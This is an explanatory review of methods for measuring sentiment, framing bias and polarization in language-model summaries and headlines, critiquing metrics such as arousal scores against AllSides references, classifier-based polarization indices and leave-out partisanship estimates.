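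The sentiment score also lacks a baseline. A model can give two differently worded answers to the same person, so some disparity will appear even if the identity has no effect. Haque and colleagues give a formula that subtracts this variation from the content score but not the sentiment score. Ranges also tend to grow with the number of items. The socioeconomic set had nine identities and the political set five, so the first would usually have a wider range even if tone varied at random. The results tables label the score only as "Sent.", so we can't be sure that 0.5 means half a point on VADER's scale.

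Haque and colleagues treat a high score as a reason for a person to read the answers, not as proof of bias, because the same news can affect groups differently. A cut in veterans' benefits is worse news for a veteran than for a student, and using the same tone for both would arguably make a model's answers worse.

### Summaries compared with their sources

When a model summarizes a text, researchers can compare the summary's tone with the original's. This largely avoids the problem of differing subjects, because a summary of a grim story should be about as grim as the story.

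Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, a paper that has also appeared as *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had four models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews from CNN and NPR. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted a change of framing whenever the two labels differed:

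| Model | Reviews with a changed label | Interviews with a changed label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

The eight rates average 21.86 percent, the paper's main figure. Complete reversals were rare. In the interviews, at most 0.1 percent of summaries changed the tone from positive to negative, and the most common change was from negative to neutral, at 8.9 to 13.1 percent. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which accounted for most of Phi-3-mini's high rate.

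One of the paper's examples shows how small a change can flip a label. A reviewer likes a tablet's apps and price, complains about its storage and battery, and is returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of it negative. The summary mentions the same likes and dislikes, but the balance shifted, with the praise taking up half a sentence and the complaints most of the rest. However, the reviewer also writes "I am disappointed", so a reader could reasonably call the original negative too, in which case the label would not have changed.

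Labelling errors could account for a good part of the result. Alessa and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 500 reviews, using the customers' star ratings as the correct answer, and it was right 92 percent of the time. Suppose it makes errors on 8 percent of sources and, independently, on 8 percent of summaries. Even if no summary changed the tone at all, the labels would differ whenever it was wrong about exactly one of the two:

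2 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.15

That is about 15 percent, roughly the rate for three of the four models on reviews. The true share of false changes is probably lower. A summary resembles its source, so the labeller will often make the same mistake on both, and some customers' star ratings don't match what they write. Still, the 21.86 percent is better understood as an upper estimate of the share of slanted summaries. The error rate for interviews is unknown because the test used only reviews.

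Instructing models to keep the original sentiment and avoid framing bias did not work reliably. With this instruction, Phi-3-mini's rate on reviews fell from 34.5 to 25.5 percent, but Llama 3.2 3B's rose from 14.9 to 24.0 percent.

In a larger and more recent study, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, five each on the left, in the centre and on the right. They had three consumer browsers, Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet, summarize each article with the browser's own summary function, producing 41,331 summaries. The researchers wrote no prompt of their own, so they could not have dictated the tone.

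The researchers measured negative sentiment, anger and fear separately. A classifier trained to find negative sentiment in news labeled each text as negative or not, and GPT-5.2 rated anger and fear as absent, moderate or strong. The researchers also had people label 25 of the articles and their 75 summaries to check how often the automatic labels agreed with the human ones.

| Emotion | Reduced, among articles that had it | Introduced, among articles that did not | Agreement with human labels |
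|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% | 85% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% | 80% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% | 74% |

The browsers differed most on anger. Edge reduced it in 73 percent of angry articles, Chrome in 53 percent and Comet in 42 percent. The results were least clear for fear, which Comet reduced in 17 percent of the articles that had it and introduced in 14 percent of those that didn't.

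These percentages are also sensitive to labelling errors. If only a few articles are angry, the ones that GPT-5.2 wrongly labels as angry will make up a noticeable share of the angry group, and most of those will seem calmer in summary. But Xia and colleagues also found that negative emotion was lower in the summaries overall on all three measures, which random errors would not produce. We can be fairly confident that summaries are calmer by these measures, but less confident about how much calmer. The tools might still score a short, formulaic summary differently from a full article, and 25 articles are too few to rule this out.

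Xia and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate each text's stance toward the two main American parties separately from its tone. Summaries moderated the stance of 41.2 percent of the articles that favoured Republicans but only 22.6 percent of those hostile to them. For Democrats the two rates were nearly equal, at 34.9 and 33.3 percent. After reading a sample, the researchers suggested that the imbalance may come from differences in how the original articles express support or hostility. A tone score would not have revealed the imbalance, because the summaries were less negative overall even though criticism of Republicans survived more often than praise.

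The two studies also judge the same change in opposite ways. When a summary turns a negative source neutral, Alessa and colleagues count it as bias the model introduced, while Xia and colleagues count it as an improvement. The first view seems right if the source was a fair account of a terrible event, and the second if it was a one-sided attack. To tell which view fits, researchers need something to compare the source with.

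## How is slant in a summary scored against a neutral reference?

Lee and colleagues took their neutral references from AllSides, the website where they had also collected their headlines. For each event, AllSides experts write a neutral summary of the articles. The researchers trained models to write similar summaries and built a metric to score them. The metric counts only the emotional words in a model's summary that are absent from the expert's.

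### The calculation

The metric uses the 2018 NRC lexicon, with its scale from 0 to 1, and has four steps:

1. Delete from the model's summary every word that also appears in the expert's summary.
2. Of the remaining words, keep those with a valence above 0.65 or below 0.35, which removes neutral words.
3. Add up the arousal scores of the words that are left.
4. Repeat this for every summary in the test set and take the average.

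For a summary *S* and a neutral reference *R*, the first three steps amount to:

score(*S*, *R*) = sum of arousal(*w*) over all words *w* that are in *S*, are not in *R*, and have a valence above 0.65 or below 0.35

On the 2025 version's scale of −1 to 1, the equivalent cut-offs are 0.3 and −0.3.

Suppose an expert writes "A court ruled that Texas' new abortion law can remain in place while clinics challenge it", and two models summarize the same event:

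- **Summary A:** "In a blow to clinics, a court ruled that Texas' controversial new abortion law can remain in place."
- **Summary B:** "Texas' new abortion law can remain in place, a court ruled, and the challenge by clinics has stalled."

The sentences are invented, but the lexicon values below come from *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The other new words, such as "to" and "has", are neutral.

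| Word absent from the reference | Valence | Arousal | Adds to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blow" (A) | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "controversial" (A) | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| "stalled" (B) | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0 |

Summary A scores 1.64 and summary B scores 0. If the expert had also called the law controversial, A would score only 0.75. The metric gives "stalled" a zero because the word falls just inside the neutral range, but Lee and colleagues themselves use it as an example of slanted wording, more negative than "put on hold".

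The first step keeps a negative subject from counting as slant. If a neutral writer calls an event a riot, a model that does the same has added no slant. The word indicates slant only if the neutral writer avoided it. Bang, Lee and Fung (2023), in *Mitigating Framing Bias with Polarity Minimization Loss*, give an example from Donald Trump's visit to a damaged church in 2020. The expert's headline mentions "Protesters", while one model wrote "Trump Visits Church Burned in Riots", so "riots" counts toward its score. Another model avoided this by writing "George Floyd Protests" instead.

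Positive and negative words both add to the total, so the score doesn't show the direction of the slant. A summary that quotes harsh attacks from both parties can score higher than one that mildly favours a single party. Lee and colleagues also report separate totals for positive and negative words, but these don't show whom the words describe.

### What 50 pairs can establish

Lee and colleagues checked the metric against human judgement. They showed people 50 pairs of generated summaries, each pair on the same issue, and asked which summary was "more biased toward one side or the other side". Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were research students from countries including China, Iran, Italy and South Korea. Lee and colleagues excluded Americans and chose people who reported no leaning in US politics.

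The majority of judges picked the summary with the higher score in 80 percent of the pairs. The Spearman correlation, a measure of how well two rankings agree, was 0.636. The correlation adds little because the judges' verdict and the metric's result each had only two possible values per pair, and 80 percent agreement on such binary choices already implies a correlation of about 0.6.

Forty matches out of 50 is far more than chance would produce, so the metric picks up something that readers notice. But with so few pairs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 89 percent. The test also can't show how well the metric separates summaries with similar scores, which researchers need to know when they compare two good models. It doesn't show that a score twice as high means twice as much slant, either.

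Judges from outside the United States are less influenced by party loyalty, but they may miss phrases that signal a side mainly to people who follow American politics. An American may recognize "heartbeat law" as the term abortion opponents prefer, while a student from another country may take it as a neutral name.

### Training models to lower the score

Bang and colleagues tried to lower the score by training a summarizer on an additional task, turning left-leaning articles into right-leaning ones and the reverse. They hoped the summarizer would learn to focus on what the two sides share. Their best version scored 1.78, compared with 2.53 for the best model from the 2022 study.

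Its BLEU score, which measures how many words and short phrases a summary shares with the expert's, fell from 12.05 to 9.31. BLEU also penalizes summaries that are too short. Across the paper's 20 training settings, the four with the lowest arousal also have the lowest BLEU. A measure of similarity in meaning barely changed, from 70.5 to 70.2 percent, so the summaries lost little meaning. Still, some of the improvement may have come from shorter summaries.

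For example, two sample summaries report that Trump will speak at a conservative conference. The earlier model's summary has 35 words and includes a sentence saying that he is expected to attack Joe Biden's immigration policies. The new model's summary has 22 words and omits that sentence. The researchers count the omission as a removal of bias, but a reader might reasonably want to know what the speech will be about.

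In a human test of 30 pairs, the majority judged the new model less biased in 16, more biased in 7 and equal in 7. The researchers report a statistically significant result (p = 0.019). But if we leave out the ties, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 about 9 percent of the time, so the test is only weak evidence for the new model.

Omitting words can lower a summary's slant score but never raise it, because every word that counts toward the score adds a positive amount. An empty summary therefore scores 0, the same as a perfect copy of the expert's summary. Leaving out the most damaging fact about a politician adds nothing to the score, although it is a clear case of informational framing.

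In *AdvSumm*, Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) train a model to write neutral summaries while shifting its internal representation of the articles in the direction that most damages the summary. They tried several sizes of shift on Flan-T5, an older Google model. ROUGE-1 measures how many individual words a summary shares with the expert's summary.

| Size of shift | ROUGE-1 | Total arousal |
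|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.81 | 3.26 |
| 0.001 | 44.38 | 2.75 |
| 0.01 | 41.07 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 14.52 | 0.45 |

The model in the last row has the best arousal score, but its ROUGE-1 score shows that it has largely stopped producing usable summaries. Gupta and colleagues print no examples from this setting, but a ruined summary could look unbiased because it contains no charged words. For example, "Texas Texas the law the law on Thursday" would score 0, as would a list of names.

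The researchers sensibly chose the third row, where arousal is 74 percent lower than at the start and ROUGE-1 has fallen by less than four points. Reporting both numbers makes a complete collapse visible, but they are not independent checks because both depend on the same reference. A word that appears in the expert's summary can raise ROUGE-1 and can never add to arousal. A model that learns to use the experts' preferred words will therefore improve on both measures, whether or not its account becomes fairer.

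Gupta and colleagues also found a scoring failure in one of their own generated articles, about DACA, a program that protects some young immigrants from deportation. The article matched the neutral one word for word except in its headline, which was "Trump to End DACA" instead of "Reports Say DACA Is Over". Its positive arousal score was zero, which the researchers considered clearly wrong given the headline.

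### Longer summaries score higher

The metric adds up charged words without dividing by length, so a longer summary has more chances to include them. Lee and colleagues tested six summarizers and printed each one's summaries of the same three events. The word counts of these samples show roughly how long each system's summaries are. BART and PEGASUS are older language models, LexRank is a program that copies the most central sentences, and Multi-News is a collection of articles with long summaries.

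| Summarizer | Average length of the three samples, in words | Total arousal, whole test set | Arousal per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on Multi-News | 167 | 8.61 | 5.2 |
| PEGASUS trained on Multi-News | 157 | 7.51 | 4.8 |
| LexRank | 60 | 4.76 | 7.9 |
| BART trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles | 53 | 3.32 | 6.3 |
| BART trained on AllSides summaries | 43 | 2.85 | 6.7 |
| The same, writing a headline first | 31 | 2.53 | 8.1 |

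The systems rank in the same order by length as by arousal. When arousal is divided by length, the two systems with the highest totals have the lowest rates, and the one with the lowest total has the highest rate. The last column is approximate because it combines the lengths of three samples with scores from the whole test set, and the last system's length leaves out its headlines. Still, length could account for much of the ranking.

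Lee and colleagues instead attribute the two highest totals to sensational material that the systems invented, including angry remarks by Trump that were not in the source articles. If such additions count as framing bias, a long summary full of them deserves a high total, and dividing by length would wrongly lower its score. But a long, accurate summary can also get a high total by covering more of a heated dispute, and readers can't distinguish the two cases from the total alone.

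The test with 50 pairs is also inconclusive. If people tend to find the longer of two summaries more biased, any score that grows with length will match their judgments fairly often. Pairs of equal length would be a much better test.

### When the score and human readers disagree

*Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs* (Lei and Huang, 2025) allows a comparison of the metric with human judgments on newer models. Lei and Huang gave some models a graph of the events in the source articles, which marked how the events were connected and which ones the articles described in moral terms. Two graduate students rated the wording of summaries of 50 events as neutral, acceptable or biased, without knowing which model had written them. The ratings below run from 0 to 100, with higher numbers for more neutral wording.

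| Model | Total arousal | Human rating of wording |
|---|---|---|
| LED with graph | 1.97 | 92.10 |
| LED | 2.45 | 81.58 |
| Llama 2 with graph | 2.46 | 91.02 |
| Lee and colleagues' model | 2.53 | 85.90 |
| Llama 2 | 2.81 | 83.33 |
| GPT-4 | 5.34 | 80.77 |

GPT-4's arousal score is more than double that of LED, an older model for long documents, yet the raters found the two models' wording almost equally neutral. LED and Llama 2 with the graph have nearly the same arousal score, but their ratings differ by more than nine points. Adding the graph lowered arousal and improved the rating for both LED and Llama 2, so the metric was better at showing the effect of one change to a model than at comparing different models.

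GPT-4 may well have scored high because its summaries were longer, but Lei and Huang don't report output lengths, so the paper can't confirm this. There is some indirect evidence for it. They trained LED on the experts' short summaries but only asked GPT-4 to summarize the articles. The raters also found that GPT-4 covered the important content 97 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for LED, and covering more usually takes more words.

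A difference in vocabulary could produce the same gap. LED was trained on thousands of expert summaries and may have learned to use the experts' preferred words, which are more likely to be exempt. When Lei and Huang added one example summary to GPT-3.5's prompt and asked it to imitate the style, its score fell from 5.52 to 4.08. The example could have made its summaries shorter, brought its vocabulary closer to the experts', or both.

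Length does not explain at least one large difference in the paper. Lei and Huang print two summaries of a court ruling on Trump's travel ban, one by Llama 2 alone and one by Llama 2 with the graph. Both have 30 words, but the first scores 3.31 and the second 1.96. To separate the two explanations, researchers should report the length of every output, ask all models for the same number of words, and give arousal per word alongside the total.

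Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. The BART model trained on Multi-News scored 8.61 in Lee and colleagues' study and 5.10 in Lei and Huang's. Lee and colleagues describe a test set of 1,188 events, while Lei and Huang describe one of 307, and other settings may differ too. Lei and Huang also compare their models with a version from Bang and colleagues that scored 2.48. The best version in Bang and colleagues' paper scored 1.78, lower than any score in Lei and Huang's own results.

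### One expert's choice of words

In the travel ban example, the expert wrote that a court "rejected" the reinstatement of the ban, while Llama 2 with the graph wrote that the court "denied" the request. The words mean the same thing here, but only "rejected" is exempt from the score. Any other strongly negative word for the same action adds to the score, so a model can look more slanted just because it paraphrases.

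The opposite problem arises when the expert uses a charged word. In the AllSides summary of a dispute over testimony to Congress, the expert quotes Trump's phrase "a kangaroo court". Every model can then use the phrase without penalty, even if it presents the accusation as fact instead of attributing it to Trump. Words in the reference are exempt wherever they appear in a summary, so if the reference says that protesters attacked police, a summary saying that police attacked protesters will score 0. The metric also can't detect negation, which a later section covers.

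A second or third neutral summary of each event would help with both problems. Researchers could exempt a synonym if any of the experts used it, and check whether a charged word was one expert's choice or a word that all of them needed. They could also recalculate each model's score with a different expert's summary as the reference. If the ranking of the models changed, the ranking would depend too much on one expert's vocabulary to be trusted.

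Expert summaries don't exist for most topics, so some researchers use other references. In *Open-Domain Event Graph Induction for Mitigating Framing Bias*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extracted the main events from left-leaning and right-leaning articles, merged them, and removed the less important ones. Their reference was the events from a centrist outlet's article, and they counted each word only once. The total score was 17.28 for the left-leaning articles, 14.16 for the right-leaning ones and 9.72 for the merged version. Some of this drop must come from removing events. Without the step that rewrites sentences in neutral language, the merged version scored 12.24, so the rewriting probably accounts for about 2.5 points.

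A centrist article is a weaker reference than an expert's summary, because it can be nearly as emotional as a partisan one. In the AllSides articles that Liu, Luo and colleagues analysed, total arousal averaged 7.52 for left-leaning articles, 7.42 for right-leaning articles and 7.29 for centrist ones. Charged words that also appear in the reference are left out of the score, so such an emotional reference will exclude many of the charged words in the text being tested.

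Scoring without a reference creates a different problem, because even a neutral summary can score well above zero. Liu, Luo and colleagues also scored summaries by having a language model pick out the words that express an attitude and then adding up the arousal of all those words. Their own model scored 1.72 on this measure, and the experts' neutral summaries scored 1.48. Treating 1.72 as the model's distance from neutral would greatly overstate its slant.

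Lee and colleagues also suggest using the source articles as the reference. This needs no expert and would work for any summary a chatbot writes. The score would then count only charged words that the model introduced, so it would help catch invented or exaggerated material. But a summary that faithfully repeated the language of a one-sided article would score 0.

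## What does a polarization index measure?

Some studies report a polarization score alongside scores for tone or arousal, but researchers use the term for at least six different quantities. Depending on the study, a high score can mean that a model's outputs are emotional, differ from one another, or resemble partisan news.

### Strength, spread and stance gap

The three simplest indices start from a tone score for each output, usually between −1 and +1. Mean strength ignores whether a score is positive or negative and averages its size:

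mean strength = (|*s*₁| + |*s*₂| + … + |*s*ₙ|) / *n*

Here *s*₁ is the score of the first output and *n* is the number of outputs. A cruder version counts the outputs that are not neutral:

share non-neutral = (positive outputs + negative outputs) / *n*

Both numbers go up when the outputs become more emotional, in either direction. Spread measures how much the outputs differ from one another in tone, usually by the standard deviation:

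spread = √(average of (*s* − average score)²)

The stance gap compares the outputs that support a policy with those that oppose it:

stance gap = average score of supporting outputs − average score of opposing outputs

Three hypothetical models each write eight headlines about a policy, four supporting it and four opposing it. Four of model A's headlines score +0.6 and four score −0.6. All eight of model B's score +0.6. Four of model C's score +0.1 and four score −0.1.

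| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tone | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Mean strength | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Share non-neutral, cut-offs at ±0.05 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share non-neutral, cut-offs at ±0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Spread | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Stance gap, if the supporting headlines have the highest scores | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Stance gap, if each side has the same mix of scores | 0 | 0 | 0 |

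Models A and B have the same mean strength, although B is always positive and A is negative half the time. Measuring spread distinguishes them, but it also ranks C as more polarized than B, even though C's headlines are almost neutral. Under the looser of VADER's two published cut-offs, all three models appear equally polarized.

Unlike the other indices, the stance gap depends on which side each score belongs to. If all of A's positive headlines support the policy, its gap is 1.2. If two of them support it and two oppose it, the gap is 0, even though the eight scores are the same.

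Strength and spread are related by a simple identity:

average of *s*² = (average score)² + spread²

For A this is 0.36 = 0 + 0.36, and for B it is 0.36 = 0.36 + 0. An index of strength therefore combines how far the average is from zero with how much the outputs vary. A study can distinguish the two by reporting the average and the spread separately.

Strength also depends on where zero is, which is a problem because neutral text often scores above zero. If a tool scored every headline 0.1 too high, B's mean strength would rise to 0.7, while the spreads and stance gaps would stay the same.

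### Scores without a formula

Researchers don't always specify which of these they used. Bang and colleagues chart a "lexical polarity rate" for six of their topics, based on the sentiment labels for the people and things in each model's headlines. They say a higher rate means more polarized descriptions, which suggests the rate is the share of mentions that aren't neutral, but they give no formula.

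*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* uses the same name for a different quantity, apparently the positive share minus the negative share. If a model described 40 of 100 people positively, 40 negatively and 20 neutrally, its rate would be 80 percent by the first definition and 0 by the second.

The Pakistani study also reports an average polarization for each model: 0.63 for Gemini, 0.61 for DeepSeek, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for GPT-4. The researchers interpret these numbers as "variability in sentiment across topics", which suggests that polarization measures spread. But they caption a chart of DeepSeek's polarization as a ranking of topics by "opinion extremity", which seems to mean strength. The paper gives no formula to show which of the two it measured.

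If each headline has a score of −1, 0 or +1, the two definitions imply considerably different shares of non-neutral headlines. If polarization is the share itself, 63 percent of Gemini's headlines and 51 percent of GPT-4's were non-neutral. If it is the standard deviation, the identity above gives about 40 percent for Gemini, because its average polarity was only +0.03, and 27 percent for GPT-4. The models would rank in the same order either way, but without knowing which definition was used, we can't tell whether most of their headlines were neutral.

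Taken literally, variability across topics would be a third quantity, the spread of the topic averages. A model would then score high if it wrote warmly about education and grimly about the death penalty, as many fair-minded writers would. The researchers found strongly negative rates for blasphemy laws, the death penalty and religious minorities' rights, especially from Gemini, so the choice of topics may explain part of Gemini's high score.

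The scores do not support their conclusions that Gemini's language is potentially more divisive and GPT-4's more balanced. Model B in the example is not balanced at all, even though its spread is zero. Because the prompts dictated a stance, Gemini may have scored higher only because it followed them more emphatically than GPT-4 did.

### The probability that a text is partisan

Lei and Huang wanted their polarization score to capture informational framing, which arousal misses. They trained a classifier on articles from AllSides to label a text as liberal, centre or conservative. A summary's polarization is the total probability that the classifier gives to the two partisan labels:

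polarization = P(liberal) + P(conservative) = 1 − P(centre)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and Lei and Huang report it multiplied by 100. It is the probability the classifier assigns to a text not resembling centrist news. It does not measure whether the text leans liberal or conservative. A summary with probabilities of 0.89 for liberal, 0.10 for centre and 0.01 for conservative scores 90. A summary with 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 also scores 90, although the classifier rates it as equally likely to be liberal or conservative.

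A classifier that couldn't distinguish between the labels at all would give each a probability of one third, for a score of 67. A score near 67 can therefore come from a moderately partisan text or from one that the classifier can't categorize. This matters because the classifier was trained on articles, and Lei and Huang apply it to short summaries. They support its validity with an F1 score of 80.19 out of 100, averaged over the three labels, but that score is for classifying articles.

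The polarization score and the arousal score sometimes rank the same systems in opposite orders:

| Summarizer | Polarization | Total arousal |
|---|---|---|
| BART trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles | 76.67 | 3.16 |
| BART trained on Multi-News | 54.47 | 5.10 |
| PEGASUS trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles | 74.45 | 3.12 |
| PEGASUS trained on Multi-News | 59.15 | 7.10 |

For both BART and PEGASUS, the version trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles looks more partisan but less emotional than the Multi-News version. Length probably explains part of this. The Multi-News versions write much longer summaries, which raises total arousal but doesn't necessarily raise a probability. A longer summary also has room for material from the left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist articles, which may make it look more centrist, while a short one may repeat the angle of a single article. Lei and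 Huang don't test these explanations, so we can't tell from either column which version has more framing bias.

The classifier also seems to respond to the style of a summary. The example summary that lowered GPT-3.5's arousal score also cut its polarization score from 77.25 to 44.29. The example may have led GPT-3.5 to leave out partisan details, to sound like AllSides, or both, and the polarization score doesn't separate these effects.

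Human ratings only partly agreed with the polarization scores. The two graduate students who rated the wording of the summaries also rated their content for ideological leaning, from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning more neutral. They rated GPT-4 and LED almost the same, at 79.49 and 78.20, although the models' polarization scores were 75.86 and 31.97. The model from Lee and colleagues had a higher polarization score than LED, at 38.51, but the raters found it clearly more neutral, at 88.46. Adding the event graph to LED and Llama 2 improved both the score and the rating. As with arousal, the score was more useful for measuring the effect of one change to a model than for comparing different models.

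### Which party's version is closer to the neutral one

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) use the name Polarization Index for yet another measure in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*. They collected 20,344 news articles from 2019 to 2024 on five disputed topics in American politics. Four models, all now old, summarized each article three times: once with no party specified, once from a Democratic viewpoint and once from a Republican one.

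The researchers then trained one classifier to tell the neutral summaries from the Democratic ones and another to tell them from the Republican ones. If two sets of summaries are very different, the classifier will usually be right. If they are almost the same, it will do little better than a coin toss, at about 50 percent. The index is the difference between the two accuracies:

*P* = accuracy (Democratic or neutral) − accuracy (Republican or neutral)

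A negative index means that the classifier was less accurate on the Democratic summaries than on the Republican ones, so the neutral summaries were closer to the Democratic ones. For example, if its accuracy were 54 percent on the Democratic summaries and 58 percent on the Republican ones, the index would be −4. A positive index means that the neutral summaries were closer to the Republican ones.

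Vijay and colleagues illustrate this with an article about hoax calls reporting shootings at schools in New Mexico. The neutral summary refers to an "urgent need for gun control", and much of its text matches the Democratic version word for word, so a reader who asked for a plain summary would have received an argument for stricter gun laws. The Republican version focuses more on the police investigation.

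The results for all the topics and models were:

| Model | Abortion | Gun control and rights | Healthcare | Immigration | LGBTQ+ rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | −4.30% | −5.21% | −6.14% | −5.66% | −2.98% |
| Mistral-7B | −3.51% | −1.14% | −2.83% | −2.95% | −1.87% |
| PaLM 2 | −2.39% | −9.49% | −4.14% | −0.89% | −2.83% |
| Vicuna-7B | −0.96% | +1.33% | +0.75% | −0.79% | −0.53% |
| Mean of the four | −2.79% | −3.63% | −3.09% | −2.57% | −2.05% |

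The topic means range from −2.05 to −3.63 percentage points of classifier accuracy, so a mean of −3.63 doesn't imply that 3.63 percent of the summaries were slanted.

Eighteen of the 20 values are negative, which is hard to attribute to chance, but the individual values are less certain. With about 4,000 articles per topic, each classifier sorted roughly 8,000 summaries, and chance could plausibly move the difference between two accuracies by about 1.5 points either way. All five of Vicuna's values are within that margin, so its +1.33 on gun control, which Vijay and colleagues suggest may be a Republican leaning, could easily be noise.

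The index also doesn't show how accurate the classifiers were. On abortion, the lowest accuracies were 52.3 percent for Democratic summaries and 53.26 percent for Republican ones, a difference that matches Vicuna's index of −0.96. The highest were 66.83 and 69.21 percent, a difference that matches PaLM 2's −2.39 apart from rounding. PaLM 2 evidently wrote three recognizably different kinds of summary, while Vicuna's were nearly indistinguishable. Vicuna's summaries may have been more even-handed, or the model may have largely failed to follow the instruction to take a party's side. A model that didn't follow the instruction at all would have an index of about zero, however slanted its summaries were.

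A more basic problem with reading the index as a leaning of the neutral summaries is that each accuracy depends on both sets of summaries, so a model that exaggerates the Republican viewpoint will also have a negative index. The Democratic summary in the New Mexico example contains the phrase "As a democrat newspaper", where the neutral one has "As a society". If a model's Republican summaries named their party more often, the classifier would recognize them more easily, and the index would become more negative even if the neutral summaries didn't change.

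Length could have a similar effect. LLaMA's Republican summaries averaged about 15 words longer than its neutral ones, and its Democratic summaries about 10 words longer, which might help a classifier pick out the Republican ones. But length can't explain PaLM 2's negative values, because its Democratic summaries differed more in length from the neutral ones than its Republican summaries did.

The index is better described as a measure of relative similarity than of polarization. It would be zero if the classifiers recognized both parties' summaries 95 percent of the time, just as it would if all three versions were identical. Researchers should therefore report the two accuracies along with the difference between them.

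### Partisan word choice

A related approach measures how much a single phrase reveals about a speaker's party. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) developed it in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* to study speeches in the US Congress from 1873 to 2016. A hypothetical observer starts out thinking that a speaker is equally likely to be a Democrat or a Republican, then hears one phrase chosen at random from the speaker's remarks. Partisanship is the average probability that the observer now assigns to the speaker's true party. A value of 0.5 means that the two parties use the same phrases equally often, and 1 means that any phrase is enough to identify the party.

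If a phrase makes up 3 in every 1,000 of the Democrats' phrases and 1 in every 1,000 of the Republicans', the observer who hears it should put the probability that the speaker is a Democrat at 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. "Estate tax" and "death tax" are well-known partisan phrases for the same thing. But most phrases are common to both parties, so the average over all phrases is usually just above 0.5. Small differences add up over a longer text. The researchers estimated that the chance of guessing a speaker's party correctly from a one-minute speech was 54 percent in 1873–75, 57 percent in 1989–90 and 73 percent in 2007–09.

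The main difficulty is that most phrases are rare. In any limited collection of speeches, one party will have used many of them more often by chance, and a simple calculation counts these chance differences as partisanship. Gentzkow and colleagues found that the resulting error can be many times larger than the real difference. Without a correction, recent speeches in their data would have appeared no more partisan than past ones.

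### How the leave-out correction works

One remedy is to leave out each speaker's own words when working out what those words reveal. Demszky, Garg and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Polarization in Social Media*, applied this version to 4.4 million tweets about 21 mass shootings. They assigned users to a party according to whether they followed more Democratic or more Republican politicians. The formula is:

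partisanship = ½ × [average over Democrats of Σ *f*ᵢ(*w*) × *d*₋ᵢ(*w*)] + ½ × [average over Republicans of Σ *f*ᵢ(*w*) × (1 − *d*₋ᵢ(*w*))]

Here *f*ᵢ(*w*) is the share of user *i*'s words and phrases that are *w*, and *d*₋ᵢ(*w*) is the probability that *w* comes from a Democrat, calculated as in the example of 3 and 1 in 1,000 but from everyone's tweets except user *i*'s. The sum runs over all words and phrases that at least two users wrote.

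A small example shows why the correction works. Suppose exactly two people use a phrase, once each, and party has no effect on who uses it. They will belong to the same party half the time and to different parties the other half.

| | Same party | Different parties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true party, own words included | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Probability of the true party, own words left out | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

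Suppose only two people use a phrase, and the phrase is unrelated to party. If we include each person's own words in the estimate, the phrase seems to predict party well. If we leave them out, the only evidence about each person comes from the other, so the estimated probability of the true party is 0 when the two belong to different parties and 1 when they belong to the same party. The average over both cases is 0.5, as it should be.

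Demszky and colleagues found values from 0.517 to 0.547 for the different shootings. Recent speeches in Congress score about 0.53, so these values are not as small as they look. When the researchers assigned users to parties at random and repeated the calculation, the scores were close to 0.5, so chance does not explain the original values.

The same check would be useful for indices based on classifier accuracy. Gentzkow and colleagues describe a study of the British House of Commons that measured partisanship by how accurately classifiers could identify a speaker's party. In invented data where party had no effect on speech, the measure still showed significant partisanship that changed over time.

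### Choice of topic and choice of words

Two groups can use different words because they discuss different subjects or because they discuss the same subject differently. Demszky and colleagues separated these two causes by sorting the tweets into eight topics, such as news, solidarity with the victims, and laws and policy. They measured partisanship between topics by replacing each tweet with its topic's name and applying the formula to the names. They measured partisanship within topics by applying the formula to each topic's tweets separately and taking a weighted average of the results.

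For most of the shootings, partisanship was higher within topics than between them. It was highest for tweets about the shooter's identity and ideology (0.55) and about laws and policy (0.54), compared with 0.51 for news. Contrasting words such as "terrorist" and "crazy" contributed to the differences. Gentzkow and colleagues likewise found that the rise in partisanship in Congress came more from how the parties talked about a topic than from which topics they chose.

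A measure of partisanship within a topic comes closer to measuring framing than a tone score does, because it can detect phrases that signal a side without sounding pleasant or unpleasant. But it doesn't separate lexical from informational framing. Two people writing about the same shooting may use different words for the gunman, or one may mention his religion and the other his age. Both kinds of difference make the writers' parties easier to guess.

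To use the formula on language models, researchers must first choose two groups of text to compare. These could be answers written for Democrats and answers written for Republicans, or supporting and opposing arguments. The score would measure how much the model's wording differs between the groups. It would not measure whether either group is fair, because two groups that use the same loaded words equally often would still score 0.5.

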